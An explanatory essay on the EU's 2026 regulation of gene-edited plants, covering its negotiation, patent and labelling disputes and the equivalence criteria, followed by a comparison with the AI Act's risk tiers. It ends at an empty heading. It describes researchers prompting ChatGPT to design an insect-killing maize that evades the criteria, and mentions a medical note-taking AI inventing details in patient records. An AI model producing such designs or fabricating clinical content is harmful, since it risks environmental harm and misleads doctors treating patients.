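# The EU's rules on new genomic techniques as a model for tiered AI regulation

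## How the 2023 proposal became law

Regulation (EU) 2026/1388 is a European Union law on plants whose DNA breeders have changed with certain new genomic techniques (NGTs), mainly gene editing. It sorts these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants could also have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, and the law exempts them from the EU's rules on genetically modified organisms (GMOs). All other NGT plants fall into category 2 and stay under those rules, with some adaptations. People who write rules for artificial intelligence may find the law useful because they are also trying to split one technology into tiers with very different duties and to replace rules that the technology has outgrown. The regulation covers only plants, so applying it to AI is an analogy.

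### Breeding, mutation and gene editing

Conventional breeders cross plants and keep the best offspring. Since the twentieth century they have also produced new variation by treating seeds with chemicals or radiation, which causes mutations at random places in the genome. They grow the surviving seeds and look for plants with useful mutations. Transgenesis, the method behind most crops the public knows as GMOs, adds genetic material from a species the plant could never cross with, such as a bacterium.

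Gene editing changes DNA at a place the breeder chooses. Its best-known tool is CRISPR, which Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna described in 2012, winning the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it in 2020. Doudna compares CRISPR to a surgical scalpel, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026). Transgenesis, an older technique, is usually compared to a blacksmith's hammer.

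The regulation covers two techniques. Targeted mutagenesis alters the DNA sequence at chosen locations, and cisgenesis inserts genetic material from the breeders' gene pool. That pool is all the genetic information in a species and in the species it can cross with, even if the cross needs laboratory help such as embryo rescue. A plant that still carries genetic material from outside the pool is not legally an NGT plant and remains subject to the old GMO rules.

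### The old law and its exemption

A law can regulate a technology based on how it was made (a process trigger) or on what it is or does (a product trigger). The choice matters most when different methods produce the same result. For example, two wheat plants with identical DNA get the same treatment under a product trigger but may get opposite treatment under a process trigger.

The EU chose a process trigger. Directive 2001/18/EC, the 2001 law on releasing GMOs into the environment, defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has been altered in a way that does not occur naturally by mating or natural recombination. Read literally, this definition includes plants bred with chemicals and radiation, which farmers had been growing for decades. The directive therefore exempts a short list of techniques, including mutagenesis, on the grounds that they have been used conventionally and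 have a long safety record. It does not make clear whether the exemption covers only the mutagenesis methods in use in 2001 or also those developed later.

The French farmers' union Confédération paysanne and other groups brought a case against the French government over the scope of the exemption (C-528/16). On 25 July 2018 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the exemption did not cover mutagenesis techniques that had appeared, or had mostly developed, since the directive was adopted. Gene editing therefore fell under full GMO law. A plant with one deliberate change to its DNA needed a risk assessment and an authorisation, while a plant with many unknown changes caused by radiation needed neither. The ruling had some logic because only the older methods had a safety record, but it made the strictness of regulation depend on the age of the method.

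The Council, where the governments of the member states sit, responded in 2019 by asking the Commission for a study of the new techniques' legal status. The Commission published the study on 29 April 2021. It concluded that GMO legislation was not fit for regulating plants from targeted mutagenesis and cisgenesis, according to the recitals, or explanatory preamble, of the adopted regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026). The Commission found the authorisation procedure and the risk assessment poorly suited to such a varied group of plants, and sometimes disproportionate or inadequate. It also saw a problem with enforcement, because in certain cases no laboratory can tell an edited plant from one that mutated naturally or came from conventional breeding. The European Network of GMO Laboratories stressed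 this limit again in 2023.

Difficulty of enforcement is a stronger objection to regulating products by how they were made than the complaint that the rules are disproportionate. Legislators can lighten a heavy procedure, but an inspector who cannot tell from the product which process was used must rely on the breeder's documents. The case against the 2001 rules was also limited, because legislators saw no sign that the requirements for transgenic plants needed changing.

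The EU has moved only partway to a product trigger. A plant enters the regulation because of the techniques that made it, which is a process trigger. Its category then depends on whether the finished plant's DNA meets the criteria of equivalence, a set of limits on the type, size and number of genetic changes. *European Parliament Approves New Genomic Techniques* (2026), from the British trade body the Fresh Produce Consortium, describes a shift from the method to the genetic characteristics of the final plant, but this fits only the second step.

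### Three years of negotiation

The Commission made its proposal on 5 July 2023. Parliament and the Council then had to agree on the same text, but the Council could not settle on a position for most of two years. Spain, which held the Council's rotating presidency, offered a compromise in December 2023 but did not win enough support. Belgium tried again on 7 February 2024, with changes meant to ease concerns about patents, and also failed to get a qualified majority. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) describes both attempts.

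Parliament moved faster, adopting its amendments on the day of the Belgian failure by 307 votes to 263, with 41 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2024). The centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group overwhelmingly backed the text, while nearly all Green and Left members rejected it, according to e-mc2.gr's *European Parliament adopts its position on gene-edited plants*. In April 2024 the Council still had no position to negotiate with, so Parliament closed its first reading by 336 votes to 238, again with 41 abstentions. It did this so that the next Parliament could pick up the file after the elections, according to the European Parliament's *New Genomic Techniques* (2024).

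Hungary, which held the Council presidency next, reopened issues that it thought earlier presidencies had rushed, and found delegations as polarised as before. It also asked the Council's lawyers about the Commission's proposed power to amend the equivalence criteria. Poland, the next presidency, returned to patents, which it considered the main outstanding issue, and in March 2025 its text became the Council's negotiating mandate. Negotiators for the Council and Parliament reached a deal that December.

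The Council adopted the deal on 21 April 2026, at a meeting of foreign ministers and without discussion. Croatia, Hungary, Austria, Romania, Slovenia and Slovakia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft minutes* (2026). The other 18 of the 27 states voted in favour. They represent 66.59% of the EU's population, according to *EU Council approves deregulation of GMOs* by Inf'OGM, a French information service critical of the law. A qualified majority requires 55% of the states and 65% of the population. The text cleared the population threshold by about 1.6 percentage points, so a single supporter of Sweden's size could have blocked it by abstaining.

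In Parliament, members from several parties tabled late amendments to restrict patents and extend labelling, most of which revived the 2024 position. Adopting any of them would have sent the text back to negotiation. An amendment at second reading needs an absolute majority of all members, and Bosse (2026) reports in *EU Parliament rejects last-minute patent amendments and passes NGT Regulation* that these fell short. On 17 June 2026 the President of Parliament declared the Council's position approved without amendments. The Council of the EU's official record, *Adoption of legislative acts following the European Parliament's second reading* (2026), gives no vote tally for that step. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 26 June, entered into force on 16 July 2026 and applies from 17 July 2028. Until then, NGT plants remain under the existing GMO rules, according to the European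 Commission.

### Patents

Disagreement over patents delayed the proposal longest, although the regulation is not a patent law. European law allows patents on plants made by technical methods, but not on plants that come exclusively from an essentially biological process such as crossing and selection. A category 1 plant can therefore be patented even though GMO law treats it as conventional. Small breeders work by crossing varieties already on the market, and their allies feared that patented traits would block access to those varieties.

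Parliament took the strictest position on patents. In January 2024, its environment committee voted 47 to 31, with 4 abstentions, for a position that would have banned all patents on NGT plants, according to the European Parliament's *New Genomic Techniques*. The full Parliament backed the ban in February. The negotiators later replaced it with a disclosure requirement. Anyone who requests category 1 status must now list the patents and published patent applications they know of that cover the plant, or declare that there are none. A requester who owns such a patent must also state whether they are willing to license it on fair and reasonable terms. An authority rejects a request that lacks this information, and the Commission publishes the answers in an open database.

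However, nobody checks the answers, which have "only declaratory value" under the regulation, and patent holders may declare that they are unwilling to license. The remaining measures are a voluntary code of conduct, an expert group and a requirement that the Commission assess the effects of patenting one year after the first NGT products reach the market. If that assessment leads to no further measures, a second follows four to six years later.

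Austria told the other governments that these provisions neither addressed its concerns about small and medium-sized breeders nor created legal certainty. The Commission responded that it would consider mandatory conditions if the system worked badly for smaller firms. The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains both statements. Breeders who wanted a binding right of access got information and a promise of review instead. Euroseeds (2026), the seed companies' association, welcomed the Council's vote. FoodIngredientsFirst reports that the organic federation IFOAM and the seed-diversity group Arche Noah warned of corporate control over Europe's genetic resources.

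### Labels, organic farms and national bans

The Commission's draft required a label on category 1 seed but not on goods in supermarkets, while Parliament wanted the words "new genomic techniques" on the products too, according to *EU Parliament votes in favour of relaxing rules on genetic modification*. The Council's view prevailed, and Parliament's environment committee accepted it in January 2026, according to *EU council adopts new NGT regulation for gene edited crops* (2026). Category 1 seed and other reproductive material will carry the mark "NGT-1" and an identification number, but food made from the plants, such as bread or oil, will carry no such label. Category 2 products keep full GMO labelling and traceability.

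The legislators reasoned that a label on seed lets any supply chain avoid NGT plants from the start. Slovakia gave the lack of a consumer label as its main reason for voting no, and Austria, Croatia and Hungary also raised it. A product label would have been hard to enforce, because no test can reliably confirm that it is accurate. The seed label and the ban on category 1 plants in organic farming are hard to enforce for the same reason.

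The ban on NGT plants in organic production caused the least conflict. The Commission and Parliament both wanted it, and the final text covers both categories. Banning category 1 plants seems inconsistent with the claim that they are equivalent to conventional ones. The European Parliament and Council wrote that the compatibility of NGTs with organic principles needs further consideration; they did not cite risk as the reason. They softened the rule for farmers by providing that accidental or technically unavoidable traces of category 1 material do not breach organic law. According to the European Parliament's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026), the Commission must later report on how producers and consumers see the ban and on the burden for organic operators.

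Austria welcomed the ban but asked how organic farmers could comply without substantial extra cost when animal feed from category 1 plants is not labelled. The peasant farmers' organisation European Coordination Via Campesina went further in *European Parliament approves the deregulation of GMO-NGT plants* (2026), accusing the EU of sacrificing the GMO-free sector.

Member states' right to opt out depends on the plant's category. They may already forbid the cultivation of an authorised GMO on their territory, and they keep that right for category 2. They have no general right to refuse category 1 plants, though they may take measures to keep them out of organic farms, particularly in places with special geography such as Mediterranean islands. Croatia and Hungary wanted national choice for every NGT plant, and Slovenia also complained of too little autonomy. The parliaments of Cyprus and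 Hungary formally objected that the draft took decisions at EU level that belonged to the states. Supporters' position follows from treating category 1 plants as legally the same as conventional ones, which would give a state no more reason to ban them than to ban any other new variety.

### Implementation and court challenges

The regulation cannot work until the European Commission supplies the missing details. The Commission's *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388*, a non-binding plan, sets out eight areas of work. The most urgent is a delegated act, which the Commission adopts but Parliament or Council can block by objecting. It will specify what a breeder must submit to show that a plant is an NGT plant and belongs in category 1. The Commission plans to publish a draft for comment in the second quarter of 2027 and adopt the act in the first quarter of 2028. Parliament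 and Council then have two months to object, and either can extend the period by two more. If the Commission adopts the act at the end of March and Parliament or Council uses the extension, the period will end after the regulation starts to apply.

A separate implementing act will cover applications for category 2, and the European Food Safety Authority will write guidance for both. The patent measures come sooner, with the code of conduct due at the end of 2027. The Commission's call for evidence on the two acts ran from 31 August to 28 September 2026. The Commission also scheduled a conference on implementation in Brussels for 3 December 2026 to collect more views from stakeholders.

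Opponents have meanwhile challenged the law in court. The Slovak government approved legal action on 2 September 2026. Prime Minister Robert Fico cited worries about the possible health effects of modified foods and called the law a matter of business, Týden.cz's *Fico* (2026) reports. Slovakia's case against Parliament and Council, C-1034/26, is before the Court of Justice. The German organic breeding association Dottenfelder Bio-Saat and others have brought a second case, T-622/26, before the EU's General Court. The case numbers come from *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*, published by GMWatch, a campaign site opposed to GMOs.

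The German-led group argues that category 1 plants are not equivalent to conventional ones, and that the law abandons precaution and infringes the freedom to run a business and the right to property. Its lawyer, Gerd Winter, concedes in GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation* that the threshold for admissibility is high. Private parties can challenge an EU legislative act only if it concerns them directly and individually, a test that few pass. Member states do not have to meet this test, so Slovakia's case is more likely to produce a ruling on the substance. Neither action automatically suspends the regulation.

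## How the law sorts plants, and whether the sorting tracks risk

The German breeders who are suing over the law say category 1 plants are not equivalent to conventional ones. They dispute Annex I of the regulation, which lists the criteria for equivalence in little more than a page. An NGT plant belongs in category 1 if it meets those criteria and its breeder did not intend it to have a trait listed in Annex II.

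### The limits in Annex I

The criteria limit changes to a plant's DNA, which is made up of units called nucleotides. In targeted mutagenesis, each change may replace or insert at most 20 nucleotides, or delete any number. No more than three of these changes may fall in any one protein-coding sequence, the part of a gene that the cell translates into a protein. This limit does not apply to introns, which the cell cuts out before translation, or to regulatory sequences, which control when and how strongly a gene is active.

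Cisgenesis has no length limit, because the material comes from the breeders' gene pool. A breeder may insert a continuous stretch of DNA from the pool or replace some of the plant's own DNA with it, and may also flip or move a stretch the plant already has. The resulting combination of sequences must already occur in the gene pool, or the change must not interrupt any of the plant's own genes. The European Parliament and Council added these conditions to exclude plants with newly rearranged genes, because the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) had found that such plants can pose new hazards.

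The law also caps the total number of changes, of all kinds, at 20 per monoploid genome, which is one complete set of a plant's chromosomes. Many plants have two sets, and wheat has six, as Inf'OGM points out. According to the recitals, the cap should be proportionate to the number of sets. Multiplying gives 40 changes for a plant with two sets and 120 for wheat, but these are not official totals. The annex gives no figures for individual crops, and it does not say whether the same edit in all six sets of wheat counts as one change or six. The European Commission may settle such points in its delegated act, or EFSA may do so in its guidance, which is due by July 2028.

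The limits differ in several ways from those in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2023).

| | 2023 proposal | 2026 regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Total changes | 20 per plant | 20 per monoploid genome |
| Changes in one protein-coding sequence | No separate limit | 3, for targeted mutagenesis |
| Replacing or inserting nucleotides | Up to 20 at a time | Up to 20 at a time |
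| Deletions | Any length | Any length |
| DNA from the gene pool | Any length, at a targeted site | Any length, with no mention of targeting |
| Flipped stretches of DNA | Any length, no further condition | Any length, under the cisgenesis conditions |
| Unplanned changes | Counted where the DNA resembles the target site | No separate rule |
| Traits excluded from category 1 | None | Herbicide tolerance, known insecticidal substances |

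The final version is more generous to crops with many chromosome sets and stricter about changes concentrated in one gene.

### Two excluded traits

Annex II excludes plants from category 1 if their breeders intended them to tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticidal substance. Legislators worried that careless use of herbicide-tolerant crops could produce resistant weeds or lead farmers to spray more, and that insecticidal plants could harm pollinators and other useful insects.

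Neither reason concerns equivalence. The recitals acknowledge that the herbicide problem arises "regardless of the breeding technique", yet an edited plant needs an authorisation while a conventionally bred plant with the same mutation and tolerance stays outside GMO law. Unlike Annex I, Annex II therefore sorts plants by their expected effects.

If a breeder slows a tomato's ripening by changing three single nucleotides in the coding sequence of one gene, the plant qualifies for category 1. A fourth change in that sequence would put it in category 2, even if the protein stayed the same. A fourth change in the gene's promoter, the regulatory sequence that switches it on, would leave it in category 1. The breeder could also delete the whole gene, which counts as one change. A crop altered to survive a weedkiller is in category 2 because of that trait, even if only a single nucleotide was changed.

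### From request to decision

A breeder who wants category 1 status must ask for it before growing the plant outdoors in the EU. The request goes to the national authority of a country where the field trial will take place. It must include DNA sequence data and studies showing that the plant is an NGT plant, that no foreign DNA remains from its development and that it meets the criteria in Annex I. The breeder must also declare that none of the intended traits is in Annex II and provide scientific evidence linking the edits to the traits.

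The authority has 30 working days from receipt to write a verification report. The Commission and the other member states then have 20 days to raise reasoned objections. If nobody objects, the authority decides within another 10 working days, so the process takes about eleven weeks. If anyone objects, the Commission consults EFSA and prepares the decision itself within 45 working days of the end of the objection period. Member states give a non-binding opinion on the Commission's draft.

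Breeders who hold no field trials in the EU, such as those importing a finished product, apply to EFSA before marketing the plant. EFSA has 30 working days to give its view, and the Commission has 30 more to prepare a decision. A declaration obtained before a field trial also covers later sale, so the plant goes through only one of the two procedures.

None of these steps includes a risk assessment. Under Recital 58, verification is technical and excludes considerations of risk assessment or risk management. The legislators could require the declaration before the first field trial because the criteria depend only on data that exist by then, not on how the plant behaves in a field. The European Commission assures the public that NGT plants will reach the market only if they are as safe as their conventional counterparts. For category 1, that assurance depends entirely on the criteria, since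 no authority examines the safety of the individual plant at this stage.

### What each category still owes

Category 1 plants need no GMO authorisation, GMO risk assessment or environmental monitoring plan. Their breeders do not have to supply a method for detecting them, and their products are exempt from GMO traceability and labelling rules. Besides the seed label and the ban in organic farming, the remaining rules mostly require disclosure. A public database lists each plant with a summary of the techniques used and the traits changed, and national catalogues of plant varieties must identify it as category 1.

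A category 1 plant must also comply with the laws that apply to any conventional plant, including those on seed, food safety and environmental liability. Authorities can still take emergency measures against a dangerous food or seed. If a change in composition significantly affects a category 1 food's nutritional value or its level of undesirable substances, the food counts as a novel food and needs a risk assessment under the separate novel food law.

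Offspring of category 1 plants keep that status without a new request, provided breeders produce them using only conventional methods. Further editing requires a new verification.

Category 2 plants need a consent or an authorisation based on a risk assessment, but the regulation lightens the procedure. Applicants must always describe the plant and its genetic changes, but they supply data on matters such as toxicity or invasiveness only where a specific risk hypothesis calls for it. They can omit a monitoring plan if they justify doing so, and adapted rules apply if no test can identify the plant. Permission normally has no time limit once it is first renewed. EFSA has six months to give its opinion on food and feed applications, or four if the plant has a trait that the law is meant to encourage, such as drought tolerance or resistance to pests. The shorter deadline excludes herbicide-tolerant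 plants but apparently covers insect-resistant ones.

### ANSES, EFSA and the number 20

ANSES, the French agency for food, environmental and occupational safety, criticised the 2023 criteria in its *Scientific analysis of Annex I to the proposal for a Regulation* (2024). Its biotechnology experts argued that risk is not proportional to the number of changes, and that a size limit on insertions "makes no biological sense" because the effect of an insertion does not grow with its length. They also objected to accepting every deletion without asking what the missing DNA did. In their view, the Commission had no scientific basis for assuming that plants with similar kinds and numbers of changes carry similar risks.

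Some of the agency's complaints were narrower. *Plants derived from new genomic techniques* (2023), ANSES's summary of the same work, noted that the proposal never defined the conventional plant with which everything was to be compared. It also asked for thresholds that depend on genome size, especially for plants with many chromosome sets. The final law adjusts for the number of sets but not for their size.

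The Commission had explained its numbers in its *Rationale for the equivalence criteria in Annex I* (2023), which reviews 90 studies of conventional breeding and natural variation. Plants treated with radiation or chemicals typically carried 30 to 100 mutations. In one study of rice exposed to fast neutrons, the average was 59 per line. Deletions ran to several hundred thousand nucleotides, so the Commission set no limit on their length. Insertions of new sequence were usually shorter than ten nucleotides, though some reached about fifty. The 20-nucleotide limit also reflects a calculation that a random sequence has to be about 19 to 21 nucleotides long before it is likely to be unique in a crop's genome, since a shorter one may already exist somewhere in the plant.

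According to the review, the cap on total changes is not higher than 20 because conventional breeders struggle to combine many specific mutations in one plant. The Commission's example was low-gluten wheat, which needs so many particular mutations that conventional methods had failed to produce it, though gene editing had made it possible. The cap was supposed to keep such complex plants out of category 1, but the final rule is far looser for wheat because wheat has six sets of chromosomes.

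Parliament asked EFSA to assess the French criticism. EFSA's GMO panel defended the criteria in its July 2024 reply, *Scientific opinion on the ANSES analysis of Annex I* (Mullins, Bresson and colleagues, 2024). Using mutation rates from studies that ANSES had cited, the panel calculated that every maize seedling has 20 to 30 new, naturally occurring mutations, so spontaneous mutation alone could produce a plant with 20 changes. The panel called the cap conservative but acknowledged that the specific number was a risk management decision.

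The maize figure is uncertain. The cited rates run from one mutation per 100 million nucleotides to one per 10 billion, and maize has roughly 2.3 billion nucleotides. Only the top of the range gives 20 or more mutations, and the bottom gives less than one. The top is probably more accurate, since the Commission's review gives an even higher rate for rice. Mullins and colleagues also report that random mutagenesis raises the number 1,000 to 10,000 times, which would mean at least 20,000 mutations in a maize plant. That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's figure of 30 to 100, even allowing for differences between species and doses. But both figures are above 20, so they still support the conclusion that breeding produces this many changes.

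Mullins and colleagues agreed with ANSES on the main scientific point, that the size of a change does not reveal its effect, but they wrote that this is equally true of conventional plants. The criteria establish similarity to plants that nobody assesses and are "not meant to define levels of risk". The panel had found no additional hazards from the new techniques themselves. On this view, a category 1 plant might be harmful, but no more so than a conventional plant with similar changes.

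This is a reasonable defence of treating the two alike, but it is not evidence that either is safe, and it depends on what counts as similar. Mundorf, Simon and Engelhard (2025), of Germany's Federal Agency for Nature Conservation, press the last point in *The European Commission's Regulatory Proposal on New Genomic Techniques in Plants*. They compare the Commission's argument to a lottery, in which some numbers come up every week but the odds of any particular ticket winning are tiny. Mutation counts show that about 20 changes will occur, but not that breeding could produce the 20 a breeder has chosen. Mutations are also unevenly spread across the genome, and breeders find it hard to combine or separate changes that lie close together.

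Their example is an edit that other researchers made in rice. It inserted 18 nucleotides at the end of a gene, adding a tag of six identical amino acids to the protein. The tag lets researchers find the protein with an antibody. It gives the plant no advantage and has no visible effect, so a breeder would have nothing to select for, and the chance of the sequence arising at that spot is practically zero. The edit would still pass under both the 2023 limits and the final ones.

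I find the lottery argument persuasive against the claim that every category 1 plant could realistically come from conventional breeding, but it is much weaker evidence that these plants are dangerous.

How likely a mutation is to occur does not determine its effects, and even a single common one can matter a great deal. The limits can also be too strict, since a harmless insertion of 21 new nucleotides sends a plant to category 2. Seed World's *EU NGT Regulation*, written for the seed trade, warns that fairly few plants may qualify for the faster category 1 route.

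### Edits designed with AI

Critics expect the number of edits to become a poorer guide to their effects as breeders use AI to choose them. Mundorf and colleagues pointed out that the 2023 proposal had no rule on the spacing between edits. A breeder could make 20 insertions of 20 nucleotides each, separated only by single nucleotides of the plant's own. The resulting stretch of DNA, with about 400 chosen nucleotides, could encode some 140 amino acids, and AI tools can already design proteins that have never existed in nature. Crossing category 1 plants could then combine several such proteins in one variety.

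The final law blocks much of this route. It allows at most three changes per coding sequence, so a breeder can write no more than 60 new nucleotides, or 20 amino acids, into an existing one. Outside coding sequences, breeders can still place edits side by side, up to the overall cap. The law also keeps the rule on crossing, so offspring can exceed the limits their parents had to meet.

Juhas, Rodekohr and colleagues (2025), in *Combining AI and new genomic techniques to 'fine-tune' plants*, tested the idea by asking ChatGPT, a public chatbot, for an insect-killing maize that would meet the 2023 criteria. They work for Testbiotech, a Munich group critical of the law, and the Aurelia Foundation in Berlin. Maize already makes a protein that stops insects from digesting their food, but only briefly, when insects attack. ChatGPT first proposed replacing the promoter of the gene for this protein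 with one from elsewhere in the maize genome that is always on. The researchers were unsure whether this would count as cisgenesis. A second design used a few small edits to disable the parts of the promoter that limit the gene's activity, and they concluded that it would certainly meet the criteria.

The researchers ran the experiment entirely on a computer and had to correct some of the chatbot's suggestions by hand. It shows that a person with a chatbot can find a plausible design within the limits. Because nobody grew the maize or fed it to an insect, it doesn't show that the plant would work or do harm.

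Under the final law, this maize would very probably fall into category 2. It would still pass Annex I, because its edits are in a promoter, where the limit of three does not apply. But its intended trait is the production of a substance known to harm insects, which Annex II excludes. The exclusion may also apply to another example from Mundorf and colleagues, a plant whose small RNA molecules switch off genes in the insects that eat it. The regulation does not define "known", so an insecticidal molecule newly designed by AI might not qualify. Annex II would then not cover the kind of novelty that worries the critics most.

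The word "intended" leaves another gap. Juhas and colleagues cite edited lettuce with 150 percent more vitamin C that also tolerated the herbicide paraquat better. A breeder who wanted only the vitamin could truthfully declare that herbicide tolerance was not an intended trait. The change in nutrition might bring the lettuce under the novel food rules, but those rules don't cover how farmers use herbicides.

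Critics are trying to add a check through the delegated act on verification. In September 2026, *Submission on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* (Robinson and Antoniou, 2026) backed a proposal from Testbiotech that breeders must show that conventional breeding or nature could plausibly produce their plant. If they could not, the plant would go into category 2. The submission also calls for full genome sequencing and measurements of the plant's proteins and other molecules, to reveal unintended changes. A plausibility test would directly answer the lottery argument, but the Commission may not be able to introduce one through a delegated act, because plausibility is not among the regulation's criteria for category 1. A plant belongs in that category if it meets Annex I and none of its intended traits is excluded.

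## What the two categories can teach about risk tiers for AI

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also divides one technology into tiers. It sorts most AI systems by their use, much as Annex II of the plant law sorts plants by their traits. It sorts the largest models by how much computation was used to train them, a technical measure closer to Annex I's limit of 20 genetic changes.

### Tiers by use and by computation

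The AI Act bans a few practices, including social scoring and most emotion recognition at work. Most of its duties concern high-risk systems. Under Article 6, these include AI safety components of products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices or lifts, and AI systems that are themselves such products. A system is also high-risk if its intended use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and border control. The provider, the company that develops the system or brings it to market, must manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

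A provider can take its own system out of the Annex III tier by concluding that the system poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) says that the Act names some conditions for this exemption but no general criteria. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Commission has published no method for calculating it. The paper warns of "risk hacking", in which providers choose their measurements so that a system lands in a lower tier.

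The rules for chatbots and deepfake tools mainly require transparency, such as telling people they are dealing with AI. Spam filters and most other software face no mandatory rules.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, which lawmakers added while negotiating the Act. The Act presumes that such a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The Commission can also put a model in the systemic-risk tier on other grounds, such as its number of users. Providers of models in this tier must do extra testing, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

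The EU amended the Act through a "digital omnibus" that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out. The second date is about two weeks after the plant rules start to apply. Neither the high-risk tier nor category 1 has operated yet, so any comparison has to rest on the legal texts.

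The omnibus kept the exemption that providers grant themselves. Providers who use it must still document their reasoning, show it to authorities on request and register the system in an EU database, though the registration requires less detail than before, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI functions that only assist users or improve performance no longer automatically make a product high-risk if their failure would not endanger anyone. The omnibus also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans were due to take effect on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

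### Gene technology law as a warning and as a model

Writers on AI have drawn opposite lessons from gene technology law. In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) use the EU's GMO legislation to warn against tying rules to a technique. In their account, the legislation targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which also produced commercially useful traits and may be at least as risky. They borrow the legal scholar Dan Burk's term "perverse innovations" for products that comply with the text of a rule but defeat its purpose.

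They expect thresholds for training computation to misclassify systems in a similar way. A threshold can miss harmful systems that need little computation, such as bots that spread misinformation, and include harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. It also becomes outdated quickly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation.

The plant history is more complicated than this, because breeders had used chemicals and radiation for random mutagenesis for decades before the EU passed its 2001 directive, and legislators exempted those methods on purpose. The law may still have made random mutagenesis more attractive. The 2018 court ruling, which left gene editing under stricter rules than random mutagenesis, is a better example of the problem. The climate example doesn't fit the AI Act either, because the Act's threshold covers only general-purpose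 models.

The worry about missing harmful models is stronger. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) also expect computation to become a poor proxy for risk, citing small specialised models and distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. They recommend that the Commission's AI Office reconsider the role of the thresholds. Their think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, received support or input for the project from Amazon and Microsoft, which have an interest in how the EU sets those thresholds.

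Wang and colleagues do not reject technical proxies altogether. They would allow them when three conditions hold:

- Rules that ignore the technique are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology or the way it is configured.
- The benefits of the technical rule outweigh the damage it may do.

Their example of the first condition is nuclear safety, where regulators cannot wait for a meltdown before acting. They think general-purpose AI may raise similar concerns, for instance if it helped someone develop a biological weapon.

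Yusoff (2025), in *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, recommends Australia's Gene Technology Act 2000, rather than the EU's gene technology rules, as a model. The Australian law prohibits all work with GMOs, from the laboratory stage onwards, unless it falls into a permitted class. An independent regulator assesses each licence application, usually in a plan of 40 to 80 pages, with advice from a scientific committee and comments from the public. The assessment leaves out economic benefits. Yusoff contrasts this with the AI Act, under which companies largely classify their own systems and the protection of health and rights competes with the aim of promoting AI.

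Yusoff concedes that the Australian approach would probably curb innovation in AI. It would also be hard to scale. Since 2001 the regulator has assessed 944 applications in its two main licence streams, or roughly 40 a year, while the Australian government counts about 650 AI companies headquartered there. To address this, Yusoff proposes working sector by sector and delegating routine cases to committees inside hospitals and firms. Australia already has 231 such committees for gene technology, which have handled a large share of its nearly 15,000 notifiable low-risk projects.

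The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Yusoff praises Australia's process trigger mainly because it brings a technology under supervision before anyone has a product to sell. Wang and colleagues object to letting the choice of technique decide how strict the rules are. A law could supervise development early without favouring one technique over another. Yusoff also describes the AI Act as having a product trigger. That fits the Act's rules for systems but not its threshold for models, which depends on how a model was made, specifically the amount of computation used in training.

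Neither work discusses the NGT Regulation or the 2023 proposal, and the comparison with category 1 that follows goes beyond both.

### What the tiers measure

| | Category 1 plants | Exemption from the high-risk list | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Number, size and type of DNA changes, plus intended traits | Significant risk of harm in the intended use | Training computation, or other criteria |
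| Starting point | GMO rules apply until an authority confirms the status | The system is high-risk until the provider exempts it | The lighter rules apply until the model meets the test |
| Who decides | A national authority or the Commission | The provider | The threshold creates a presumption, and the Commission can add models |
| Comparison with | Conventional plants | Nothing specific | Nothing specific |

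Annex I and the computation threshold are both technical proxies that are easier to check than risk itself. Crossing 10^25 operations leads to more testing, which may show that the model is fairly safe, so an error there may cost a company money. But a plant that falls within Annex I gets no GMO risk assessment, so an error may let a harmful plant through without anyone checking for the harm.

The contrast is only partial, since a model below the threshold also avoids the extra testing. But the Commission can move that model into the upper tier on other grounds, while the authority that verifies a plant has no such discretion if the plant meets the criteria.

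Annex I would probably fail the first two conditions that Wang and colleagues set. Canada regulates plants by their new traits, as Yusoff notes, so regulating plants without regard to technique is practical. The EU's food safety authority also found no additional hazards from the editing techniques themselves. Both points are objections to having any special rules for edited plants, and category 1 partly removes such rules. The computation threshold has a stronger case for passing, because regulators cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model and some of the possible harms are irreversible. It is still unclear whether computation tracks those harms well enough.

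Both laws also rely on what a company intends, which is why the vitamin C lettuce could stay in category 1 despite tolerating a herbicide. Yusoff gives AI examples of the same weakness. An app that estimates fertility from body temperature can change tier depending on whether its stated purpose is conception or contraception. A note-taking tool for doctors may count as minimal risk, yet it can add invented details to a patient's record that doctors may then base treatment on.

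The omnibus contains a partial remedy. Its ban on sexual images made without consent covers both systems intended to produce them and systems that foreseeably and reproducibly do so when the provider has not taken adequate precautions. On this point AI law is the better model for the plant law, because a similar test in Annex II would cover the lettuce if its breeder could have foreseen the herbicide tolerance.

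### Who decides

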